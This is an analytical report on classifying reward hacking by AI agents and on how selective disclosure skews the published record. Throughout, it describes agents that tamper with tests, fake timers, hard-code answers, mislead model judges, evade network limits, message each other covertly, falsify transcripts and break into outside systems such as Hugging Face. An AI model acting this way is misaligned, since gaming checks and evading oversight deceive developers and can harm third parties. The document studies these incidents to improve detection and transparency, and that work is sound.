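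This much detail helps people write detectors or check that a test set is varied. TRACE can't show which hacks are common, because Deshpande and colleagues wrote the taxonomy first and then had Claude Opus 4.5 generate conversations to fit it. Even so, about 39 percent of the conversations show more than one type of hack.

TRACE extends an older scheme from *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). That scheme has only six categories, but they overlap. Exploiting a bug in the reward computation counts as reward tampering, while exploiting a bug in the environment counts as an "exploitation pattern". The Qbert case could go in either category because the researchers never found out what the bug was.

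The eleven labels in *Terminal Wrench* overlap by design, with an average of about 1.8 per hack. They also describe different kinds of things. "Binary-hijacking" names an exploit, while "constraint-loophole", for solutions that satisfy the letter of a task but violate its intent, comes close to naming a flaw. "Hollow-implementation" describes the finished program, and "deceptive-rationalization" describes how the model presented its work, which is nearer to evidence of intent. The labels are useful for finding transcripts, but a chart of their shares would mix these categories. For a taxonomy of flaws, the dataset is valuable mainly because it includes the original tasks, so a coder can inspect the verifier for the weakness.

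Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, records every category that a run triggers and then picks a primary one by a fixed order of precedence:

1. tampering with the evaluation
2. disrupting the evaluation, for example by crashing it
3. skipping required steps or forging their results
4. using leaked information
5. gaming a proxy measure or the software that reads the output
6. special-casing the visible checks

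Direct attacks on the evaluation come first. The categories are types of exploit, which software assigns from logged commands and file changes without judging what the model was thinking. This makes the scheme good for comparing models. Each case has one primary label, so the shares add up to 100 percent.

However, the order of precedence can hide the flaw. In one of Thaman's examples, an agent had to build and evaluate a machine-learning model in five steps. It read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never loaded the model, and handed in invented results with an empty model file. Thaman classifies this as skipping steps. The repair is to make the checker load and test the model. The lower-ranked category of proxy gaming would have pointed to that repair more directly, because it includes empty output that passes a shallow format check.

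Thaman's experiments with repairs reveal more about flaws than the labels do. Before any repairs, agents used exploits in 6.5 percent of runs. Restricting file access cut this rate by 37 percent, randomising intermediate outputs by 20 percent, protecting evaluation boundaries by 42 percent, and verifying each step by 32 percent. All four together cut it by 88 percent. The separate reductions add up to 131 percent, so more than one repair must have been able to prevent some of the exploits, unless chance or changes in the agents' behaviour account for the excess. A scheme that allows only one flaw per case could not record this overlap.

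The differences between the schemes are clear when they are applied to a single case, such as the agent in MALT that faked the clock to make its program look fast.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Most useful for | Where the faked clock goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | exploits, by where they act | a first division of varied cases | environment level |
| Deshpande and colleagues | exploits, by target | writing and testing detectors | runtime manipulation |
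| *Terminal Wrench* | exploits, flaws, results and signs of intent | finding transcripts | metric-spoofing, perhaps also binary-hijacking |
| Thaman | exploits, by logged action | comparing models | tampering, which outranks proxy gaming |

None of these categories tells a builder to run the submission where it cannot reach the timer.

### What RH-Detect loses by merging labels

RH-Detect assigns each example to one of six categories: output style gaming, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. The first five are kinds of exploit, while deception is about concealment. RH-Detect uses rules to translate the original datasets' labels into these categories, and some of the translations are wrong or lose information.

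It classifies MALT's label "ignores task instructions" as test modification, a kind of evaluation gaming. But in METR's example of this label, the agent wrote its own training responses although the task prohibited hand-written ones, and it changed no test. METR also mentions models using a forbidden software library. The label means only that the model broke a rule. Some runs with this label may also have involved modified tests, but confirming that would require the transcripts.

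A MALT run can have several labels, but RH-Detect keeps only the first that applies in this order: sabotage, hard-coded solutions, bypassed constraints, ignored instructions. A run that both hard-coded an answer and bypassed a constraint therefore appears only as hard-coding. RH-Detect also has a subcategory for timing manipulation, but if METR labelled the faked-clock run as bypassing constraints, RH-Detect would put it under interference with the file system or runtime instead.

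Including sabotage also changes what counts as a hack, because a model that sabotages a task underperforms on purpose, while a model that hacks one exploits a flaw to score well. RH-Detect takes 286 hacking runs from MALT and notes that only the sabotage runs were elicited. MALT has at most 137 unelicited runs under its reward-hacking and miscellaneous labels, so at least 149 of the 286 must be runs in which METR had told a model to underperform.

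RH-Detect can also categorize the same act differently depending on which dataset it came from. It treats rewriting a test file so that it always passes as evaluation gaming in TRACE, but treats removing the real check from the test file as reward tampering in Countdown-Code, a dataset based on an arithmetic game. The four stronger detectors were 98 to 100 percent accurate on reward tampering, but all 334 examples of it in RH-Detect's main experiment come from Countdown-Code, so the result may not hold for tampering in general.

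The mapping for TRACE seems to contain a numbering error. It assigns TRACE's group 1.2 to hard-coded lookup and 1.3 to coverage gaming, which means implementing only what the tests exercise. TRACE defines 1.2 as poor solution quality and 1.3 as exploiting information sources. The assigned labels would fit subgroups 1.1.2 and 1.1.3. Unless the released data use different numbers, the mapping would count a program padded with comments as hard-coding.

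RH-Detect preserves the source of each example, so a coder can reclassify it. This is why the record format has a field for the original label.

### Categories based on repairs

A taxonomy of flaws can take its categories from what a builder would have to change. Five categories cover most of the cases in the public record:

| Category | What made the exploit possible | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | the score rewards something other than the task, or rejects correct work | change what earns points |
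| Exposed answer | the model can read the answer inside the environment | remove or hide the answer |
| Outside access | the model can fetch an answer or help from elsewhere | close the route |
| Alterable scoring | the submission can change the tests, the scoring code, the clock or a file they depend on | score the work where the submission cannot interfere |
| Swayable judge | text in the submission can confuse or instruct a model that scores it | change the judge or add another check |

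To choose a category, the coder asks which single change to the environment would have made the exploit fail while leaving an honest solution possible. If either of two changes would have been enough, the coder records both flaws. The hardening process in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* shows why the categories need to be separate. It begins by copying only the expected output files into a new sandbox (an isolated workspace) and scoring them there. This keeps the submission from interfering with the scoring, but it would not help if the model had already read the answer or if the tests accepted incorrect solutions.

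Cases with faulty tests need a written sorting rule, because the same defect can lead to different exploits. Without any intervention, the models in Gomez's experiment hard-coded answers in 50 episodes and tampered with test files in 35. All 85 episodes involved problems whose tests rejected valid solutions or contained bad data, so "scoring rule" applies to all of them. "Alterable scoring" also applies to the 35 tampering episodes. "Exposed answer" applies to a hard-coding episode only if the model took its values from a test file, because Gomez also counts copying answers from the problem statement as hard-coding.

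Gomez counts any change to the test files as reward hacking, even if the solution is correct, whereas Gabor and colleagues did not count Gemini's tidying up of such files. Someone classifying environment flaws can record in both cases that the model could change the test files, and mention the disagreement about hacking in a note.

The rules for choosing a category should ignore the model's intent, because a one-paragraph account of a single run can't show what it was. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weaker model may trigger a planted bug by accident. Finding out why a model did something can take a separate investigation. *Why do models task game* compares models' behaviour across many contexts to separate possible motives, and finds that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and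 about the grader's ability.

Zhang's study of coding sessions is a good model for writing down the sorting rules. Each of its rubrics contains a definition, a decision procedure, worked examples and a way to flag a "tough call". Zhang's team tried the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen runs, checked the results and then rewrote the rubrics. Anyone sorting cases can do the same with a small batch before starting on the rest.

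### Six cases

*Gaia2* (2026), a paper from Meta on a benchmark for AI agents, describes a hack that appeared during reinforcement learning. The verifier relied partly on a language model judge. In search tasks, where a successful agent makes only one write action, the agent learned to fill that action with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. The strings overwhelmed the judge, which passed work it should have failed. Adding a general check on the style of the output stopped the hack.

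The table below lists the codes for this case and five others. Of the six, one comes from the crowdsourced list, three from an evaluator and two from developers. None of them was elicited.

| Case | Public source | Setting | Exploit | Flaw | Raised the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | crowdsourced list | training | circled to hit the same targets | scoring rule | yes |
| Linked model | METR | evaluation | linked to a reference model instead of training one | exposed answer; scoring rule | not stated |
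| Faked clock | METR | evaluation | replaced the clock function | alterable scoring | not stated |
| Known problems | METR | evaluation | hard-coded solutions to two named problems | unknown | not stated |
| Code-like strings | *Gaia2* | training | filled its output with complex strings | swayable judge | yes |
| Fetched fixes | Alibaba's Qwen report | training | reconnected to GitHub and downloaded fixes | outside access | probably |

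METR's labels mark attempts, whether or not they succeeded, so its three cases have "not stated" in the last column.

The linked model case fits two categories because the builder could have stopped it either by hiding the reference weights or by making the scoring code check that training had taken place. This holds only if the agent linked to the weights that the scoring code used for comparison. The agent's comment suggests that it did, since it wrote that linking the reference model guarantees a minimal difference. But METR calls the linked model the base model. If that means the model before fine-tuning, the builder couldn't hide it because the task has to supply it, and changing the scoring code would be the only repair.

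In the known-problems case, the agent reported that its final program contained correct solutions to problems called "Three Little Pigs" and "Odd Cows Easy". It did not say where the solutions came from. It could have read them in an answer file, remembered them from its training data, or solved practice problems that later appeared in the test. A builder could fix the first by removing the answer file, but would need new problems to fix the other two.

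### When to leave the flaw unknown

As the last two examples show, a case gets two categories when the evidence supports two flaws, and "flaw unknown" when the evidence is compatible with several flaws but doesn't establish any of them. A coder should not choose the most common category as a best guess, because that would make common categories look even more common.

A coder can sometimes assign a category when a technical detail is missing, and mark only the cause as "unknown". Anthropic did not explain how Mythos Preview got around its network restrictions, but the downloads show that the model had outside access. The *Gaia2* case clearly involves a swayable judge, even though the paper doesn't establish why the strings swayed it.

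"Unknown" also differs from "none", which covers attempts that revealed no flaw in the environment. For example, SWE-bench Verified's scoring system undid models' edits to the test files, so those attempts belong under "none". The programming-contest runs in which o3 looked for answers that did not exist belong there too.

Cases whose flaw is unknown should stay in the totals. Suppose 20 of 100 cases involve alterable scoring and 30 have an unknown flaw. Alterable scoring could then account for between 20 and 50 percent of the cases. Dropping the unknown cases would give 29 percent, but that figure is right only if alterable scoring is equally common among them, and hacks that are hard to explain may well differ from the rest.

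### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code a sample of cases independently, to see whether the written rules lead them to the same answers. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because two coders who rarely use a category will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

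A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders decide whether "alterable scoring" applies to each of 40 cases:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The two coders agree on 34 of the 40 cases, a proportion of 0.85. Coder A says yes to 20 percent of cases and coder B to 25 percent, so by chance both would say yes in 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of cases and both would say no in 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The coders should discuss the six disagreements, rewrite the rule and try it on new cases. Since a case can have several flaws, they need a separate kappa for each category.

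Thaman checked the benchmark's software by hand and agreed with it on 47 of 50 flagged runs and all 50 unflagged ones. Observed agreement is 0.97 and chance agreement is 0.50, which gives a kappa of 0.94. This measures agreement on whether a hack occurred, not on its category. The sample is also too small to rule out many missed hacks. Finding none in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with hacks in about 6 percent of unflagged runs. If the software flags only 6.5 percent of all runs, there could be nearly as many missed hacks as detected ones.

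Deshpande and colleagues report agreement among three software engineers on TRACE, with a kappa of 0.776 for whether a conversation contains a hack and 0.820 for the type of hack. Shihab and colleagues report 0.847 among three experts. Cohen's kappa compares two coders, so a figure for three has to be an average over pairs or a related statistic. Agreement on TRACE is probably higher than it would be on real transcripts, because the model that generated the conversations was given the type of hack each one should show.

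Even a perfect kappa shows only that the coders applied the rules the same way. Two people who followed RH-Detect's mapping for MALT would always label an agent that trained on hand-written responses as having modified a test, even if it hadn't.

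## How selective publication shapes the record

A taxonomy can be misleading even when two coders agree on every case, because they can only code the cases that reach them. A hack becomes an entry only after getting through several steps, so a kind of hack that gets through them easily will look common even if it is rare.

### From a hack to an entry

The hack has to happen, and a person or a program has to detect it. Whoever holds the transcript then has to clear the case for publication. The published account needs enough detail for a reader to identify the flaw, and the compiler of the taxonomy has to find that account and include it. For any category of hack, the expected number of entries is:

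published count = true count × P(detected) × P(cleared) × P(described) × P(collected)

Each probability applies only to the hacks that passed the step before it.

In an invented example, models tamper with tests 1,000 times and mislead a judging model 1,000 times. The person compiling the taxonomy finds every usable account, so only the three steps from detection to description affect how many cases of each kind reach the taxonomy.

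| | Tampered tests | Misled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that happen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) |
| Cleared for publication | 400 (50%) | 50 (25%) |
| Described in usable detail | 200 (50%) | 10 (20%) |

Tampering and misleading a judge were equally common, but readers see 20 cases of tampering for every case of a misled judge. No single step accounts for most of this distortion. Tampering is four times as likely to be detected, twice as likely to be cleared for publication and two and a half times as likely to be described well, and these factors multiply to 20.

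No one can work out the true counts from the published counts of 200 and 10. The ratio of the published counts is the ratio of the true counts multiplied by the ratio of the two kinds' chances of being published, and only the product is known. A ratio of 20 to 1 would also appear if tampering were 20 times as common and both kinds had the same chance of being published, or if misled judges were five times as common but tampering was 100 times as likely to be published. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because a record with 2,000 and 100 entries would be just as ambiguous.

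A category can also be empty because its hacks are unlikely to be published. In the example, each case of a model misleading a judge has a 1 percent chance of becoming an entry, so 100 such cases would have a 37 percent chance of producing no entries. Trends are unreliable too, because detection rates change. A developer that goes from detecting 20 percent of hacks to 40 percent will publish twice as many, other things being equal, even if its models behave as before.

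### Where real cases drop out

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows how cases go undetected. In July 2026 the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case of similar severity. This result is reassuring about break-ins, but a scan for internet access would not detect a model that read an answer file inside its own sandbox.

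People can also discard cases that software has caught. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer. Testers at the UK government's AISI revised their cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives. Such tuning can also remove doubtful cases, leaving mainly blatant ones.

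Other hacks are disclosed in too little detail to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. These could be the most valuable cases for a taxonomy of flaws that any developer has mentioned, but Anthropic's post about the freeze gives no breakdown, so none of them can become an entry. The same post describes one episode from February in much more detail. Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. A coder can classify that episode, though it may be less typical than the flagged environments.

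How compilers collect material also shapes the record. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in AI developers' documentation, with information about usage alone under 97 headings. A compiler who searches for a section called "reward hacking" will therefore miss relevant material. The Reward Hacking in the Wild project collects reports from GitHub issues, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, but its published figures exclude posts from X and any report whose label has a confidence score below 0.9. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4 percent of the remaining reports and test tampering for 1.2 percent. Those shares would probably change if the project collected from developers' training logs instead.

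### METR's catalog of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. METR compiled it for the Frontier Risk Report and has added to it since. Many of the incidents are reward hacks, but the catalog's subject is broader. The incidents came from several sources, each with its own selection:

| Source | Incidents | How they entered the catalog |
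|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of models that companies had shared | 18 | METR picked the ones it found most interesting |
| Anthropic system cards | 21 | Anthropic published them, and METR took every incident described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI published them, and METR applied the same rule |
| Companies in the Frontier Risk assessment | 2 | the companies shared them anonymously |

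METR chose 18 "interesting" hacks from more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating. It calls its selection review quick and ad hoc. The chosen hacks are presumably more inventive or more alarming than the rest, so they are a poor guide to how agents usually cheat. METR also thinks there were probably other attempts to cheat that failed.

METR had an AI agent search public documents for incidents, and the 24 from this source depend on what developers wrote. Of Anthropic's 21 incidents, 13 involve Mythos Preview, seven involve Opus 4.7 and one involves Opus 4.6. These counts don't show that Mythos Preview misbehaved 13 times as often as Opus 4.6, because the difference may come from how Anthropic wrote the two system cards. The Opus 4.6 card mostly lists kinds of behaviour, and METR needed individual incidents.

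METR warns that public accounts often contain very little information, which makes incidents harder to grade and interpret. It also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. METR left out evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour, which removes one common source of confusion.

In 25 of the catalog's 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. In none did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But the catalog includes only incidents that someone detected, and it would probably have missed any in which an agent successfully erased its traces.

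### The same scenarios for every developer

Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public incidents and OpenAI for the other three. None comes from Google, Meta or xAI. These counts include only public incidents, so they don't show that Anthropic's models behave worse than other companies'.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* allows a fairer comparison because it runs each model on the same 25 scenarios. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, supplies the figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

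| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates in the tracker all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. These two developers also supplied every public incident in METR's catalog, while the two developers with the worst results supplied none.

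However, METR's public incidents from Anthropic involve Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, whereas the table lists later Claude models, so the tracker can't show that Anthropic's models cheated less than Google's in early 2026. It does show that a developer's share of published incidents is an unreliable guide to how its models compare with others. A single rate per developer would also be misleading, since rates for the three Gemini models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

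Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which removes the clearance step, but it still chose the scenarios and the models. The reward-hacking test covers 20 models, while the tracker has reports on 78. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it prevents outsiders from inspecting the environments for flaws, so the tracker is much better for comparing developers than for building a taxonomy.

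### Why general transparency scores are a poor guide

Published ratings of developers' openness are too broad to help a compiler correct for uneven disclosure of reward hacking. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation for five leading models and found investigations of reward hacking only in the material on Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Yet they credit OpenAI's GPT-5 with the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests for deception.

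Language models then scored the documentation of 50 models. Developers lost more points on deceptive behaviour than on any other topic. It was worth four points per model, and they lost 148 of a possible 200, or 74 percent. The scoring scheme has no item for reward hacking, so a developer could leave the subject out without losing a point for it. xAI scored about 80 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which relies on a panel of seven experts, rates xAI very differently. In July 2026 the panel gave xAI a D for information sharing, Meta a D+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Anthropic a B+. The grades cover incidents, but also such things as system prompts, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation. Google DeepMind and OpenAI received the same grade, yet METR's agent found three usable incidents in OpenAI's public documents and none in Google's. Neither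 rating can be used to estimate how likely a particular developer is to publish a reward hack.

A developer's overall grade can also hide useful disclosures, such as Alibaba's account of how its coding model fetched fixes from GitHub. Alibaba Cloud received a D for information sharing, but the index credits it with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

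When an outside evaluator finds a hack in a model that a developer shared privately, the evaluator's agreement with the developer determines what the evaluator may publish. METR has described its terms in unusual detail, and they vary between projects.

| Project | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss testing, October 2025 | review and approve the post |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | withhold, redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently |
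| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | review and approve the post |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | set the scope and redact non-public information |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI, from November 2026 | agree the scope, redact confidential information and ask for delays |

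In the October 2025 project, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain its open-weight model to be dangerous. METR (2025) noted that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit the post to OpenAI for approval. The Sol evaluation had a similar requirement. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions or the tone. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

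METR had more freedom with the Frontier Risk Report, because the four participating companies had no right to approve the text. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. However, the terms allowed a company to withdraw without an announcement at any point before it had approved its own information for release, so readers don't know whether any other company joined and left.

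Companies could also have details removed, and some supporting details were removed without a note because METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a coder may find no contrast between developers in the report even if their models differ.

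More recent agreements go further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements make it harder for a company to suppress a conclusion, but they may be less help in building a taxonomy, because even a narrow redaction can remove the technical cause of a hack, which is needed to classify it.

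For most other evaluations, outsiders don't know the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant private access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers often cannot tell whether a negative finding was softened or withheld. The paper, whose authors include METR staff, calls for standard terms of engagement and disclosure of financial ties. It also says companies should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

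### What the law requires

No major reporting rule requires developers to publish ordinary reward hacks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The clause closest to reward hacking covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It applies only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the conduct shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that special-cases a unit test or reads an answer file would not normally qualify. The law also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a case that did qualify might still be missing from a taxonomy.

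Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as death or serious damage to property, so a hack that only spoils a training run doesn't qualify.

SB 53 and the EU code also address developers' internal use of models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the EU code calls for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must disclose or make public.

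Companies' own commitments have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company said it aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but few reward hacks would come near that threshold.

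### How the Hugging Face story changed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far a case can change between the first public account and later ones.

| Date | Account | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI | the role of OpenAI's own models, which it had been evaluating |
| August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
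| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report | the warning signs since May and how staff responded |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research | the number of agents, their reasoning and their attempts to falsify transcripts |

Someone classifying incidents in late July would have recorded a single incident in an evaluation. OpenAI's August report traces the behaviour back to training runs in May, when agents faced tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. The agents began leaving messages for one another, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity by May 26, eight weeks before OpenAI's public disclosure. After an alert on June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July they found a serious compromise of an internal service, deployed fixes and resumed the evaluations on July 7. OpenAI says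 the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages were.

Given these details, a coder should now classify the setting as both training and evaluation, and record the impossible tasks as a reason the agents looked for another way to score.

The agents' purpose is less settled. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answer keys. OpenAI describes agents who inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), published a day after both reports, says that around 700 agents took part to obtain the answers. In December, InternetUA still described the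 motive as a search for answers. A coder who relied on news coverage could easily enter the wrong purpose.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues also had limits. OpenAI restricted its scope to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the incidents in May. The investigators had seven questions to answer. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice, partly to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

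The investigators saw more evidence than was published. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. Someone coding the incident from OpenAI's report alone would know a good deal about what happened but rather little about the agents' motives.

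Anthropic revised its first account of its own incidents. On July 30 it called them closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis. Fast disclosure is still valuable, but a coder should treat the first account as provisional and check for a later one before settling on a category.

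### The case for withholding, and the cost of openness

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details. Charnock and colleagues accept that information about internal models can reveal research strategy to competitors, and that details of safeguards can help attackers or misaligned models evade them. A full description of a successful exploit can also show others how to repeat it. Mamirov and colleagues add that thorough documentation takes a lot of staff time.

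Charnock and colleagues propose publishing high-level summaries, giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, and delaying the release of some information. For a taxonomy, delayed release is much better than a high-level summary, because a delayed account can still identify the flaw when it appears, while a permanent summary such as "the model bypassed restrictions" may never do so.

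Publishing can also hurt a developer's reputation. METR's catalog includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, and a careless reader could use that number against the company while ignoring developers that published nothing. Wijk and colleagues at METR say they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Even so, writing a report with future access in mind can make it less informative.

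That compromise has critics. A reader who commented on METR's Frontier Risk post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Jackson and Ford call the limits of the Hugging Face investigation terrifying. METR itself wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers could run the models involved and study the training data. That access would help a taxonomy more than more polished anecdotes would.

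METR's evaluation of Sol also gives a reason to find published misbehaviour reassuring. METR found the model's cheating and concealment fairly overt, and OpenAI had shared incidents from its own monitoring. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It gave OpenAI credit for not training against the model's written reasoning.

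The argument has some force, since a company that finds and reports embarrassing behaviour is probably looking for it. But the fact that a company catches overt misbehaviour is weak evidence that it would catch misbehaviour a model conceals well. METR acknowledges that an evaluation before release cannot settle this without deep access to internal systems. OpenAI's August report weakens the argument further. When METR published its assessment of Sol in June, OpenAI staff had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and the company had not responded adequately. This happened in research runs, not in the internal deployments METR had praised OpenAI for monitoring, so it does not directly refute METR. But it does show that one part of a company can detect a problem that the people who decide on a response, or on publication, do not understand.

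Written rules for publication would make selection easier to judge. Anthropic has said it will regularly publish what it learns about model behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it publishes those criteria and follows them, readers will know which cases to expect and can draw firmer conclusions when no such case appears.

### Beliefs that selection could produce

One of the least secure conclusions from published cases is that reward hacks are mainly a coding problem. Hacks in code are easier to detect because they leave changed files and failed tests that software can check, while a model that games a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers leaves only slightly worse prose. The sources also favour code, since METR's own tests are largely software tasks and Reward Hacking in the Wild collects reports from sites where programmers gather. Even in that collection,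 reports of sycophancy outnumber those labelled as reward hacking by 328 to 217, and some of that sycophancy may itself result from training that rewarded agreeable answers. Most hacks may still occur in coding, but the published cases would lean towards code even if they did not.

The impression that models hack openly is similarly weak, because hacks that a model announces in its reasoning are the easiest to find. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Asking models afterwards does not solve the problem, because they did not reliably admit to cheating in AISI's tests.

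Published hacks probably also succeed more often than hacks in general. METR's pool of cheating solutions probably missed failed attempts, and the failed flag guesses in CAISI's logs suggest how many failures a list of successes can leave out.

Anthropic dominates the public part of METR's catalog because it describes individual incidents at length. Perhaps the easiest mistake is to conclude that reward hacking is typical of one developer. Nothing in the tracker suggests that Anthropic's current models are unusually prone to cheating, and Google's results there show that a lack of published cases isn't evidence of good behaviour.

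## Estimating what the record misses

An outsider cannot count unpublished hacks but can use two short calculations to estimate how incomplete a set of cases is. The first uses the overlap between two detection methods to estimate how many hacks both missed. The second uses categories that contain only one case to estimate how often new categories will turn up.

### Hacks that two detectors miss

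In 2025, METR compared its two detection methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The search for high scores found 3 real hacks and the monitoring model found 4, with 2 found by both, so METR knew of 5 hacks in all.

The score search found 2 of the monitor's 4 hacks, or half. If it also found half of all the hacks in the set, its 3 hacks imply a total of 6, and one hack escaped both methods. In general:

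estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both = 3 × 4 / 2 = 6

Ecologists call this capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

Five hacks are far too few for a reliable estimate. With one hack in common instead of two, the formula would give a total of 12, and with three it would give 4. A much larger true total could also have produced METR's result. If the runs had contained 10 hacks, and one method had found 3 at random and the other 4, they would have had at least 2 in common a third of the time. With 20 hacks, this would still happen about 9 percent of the time.

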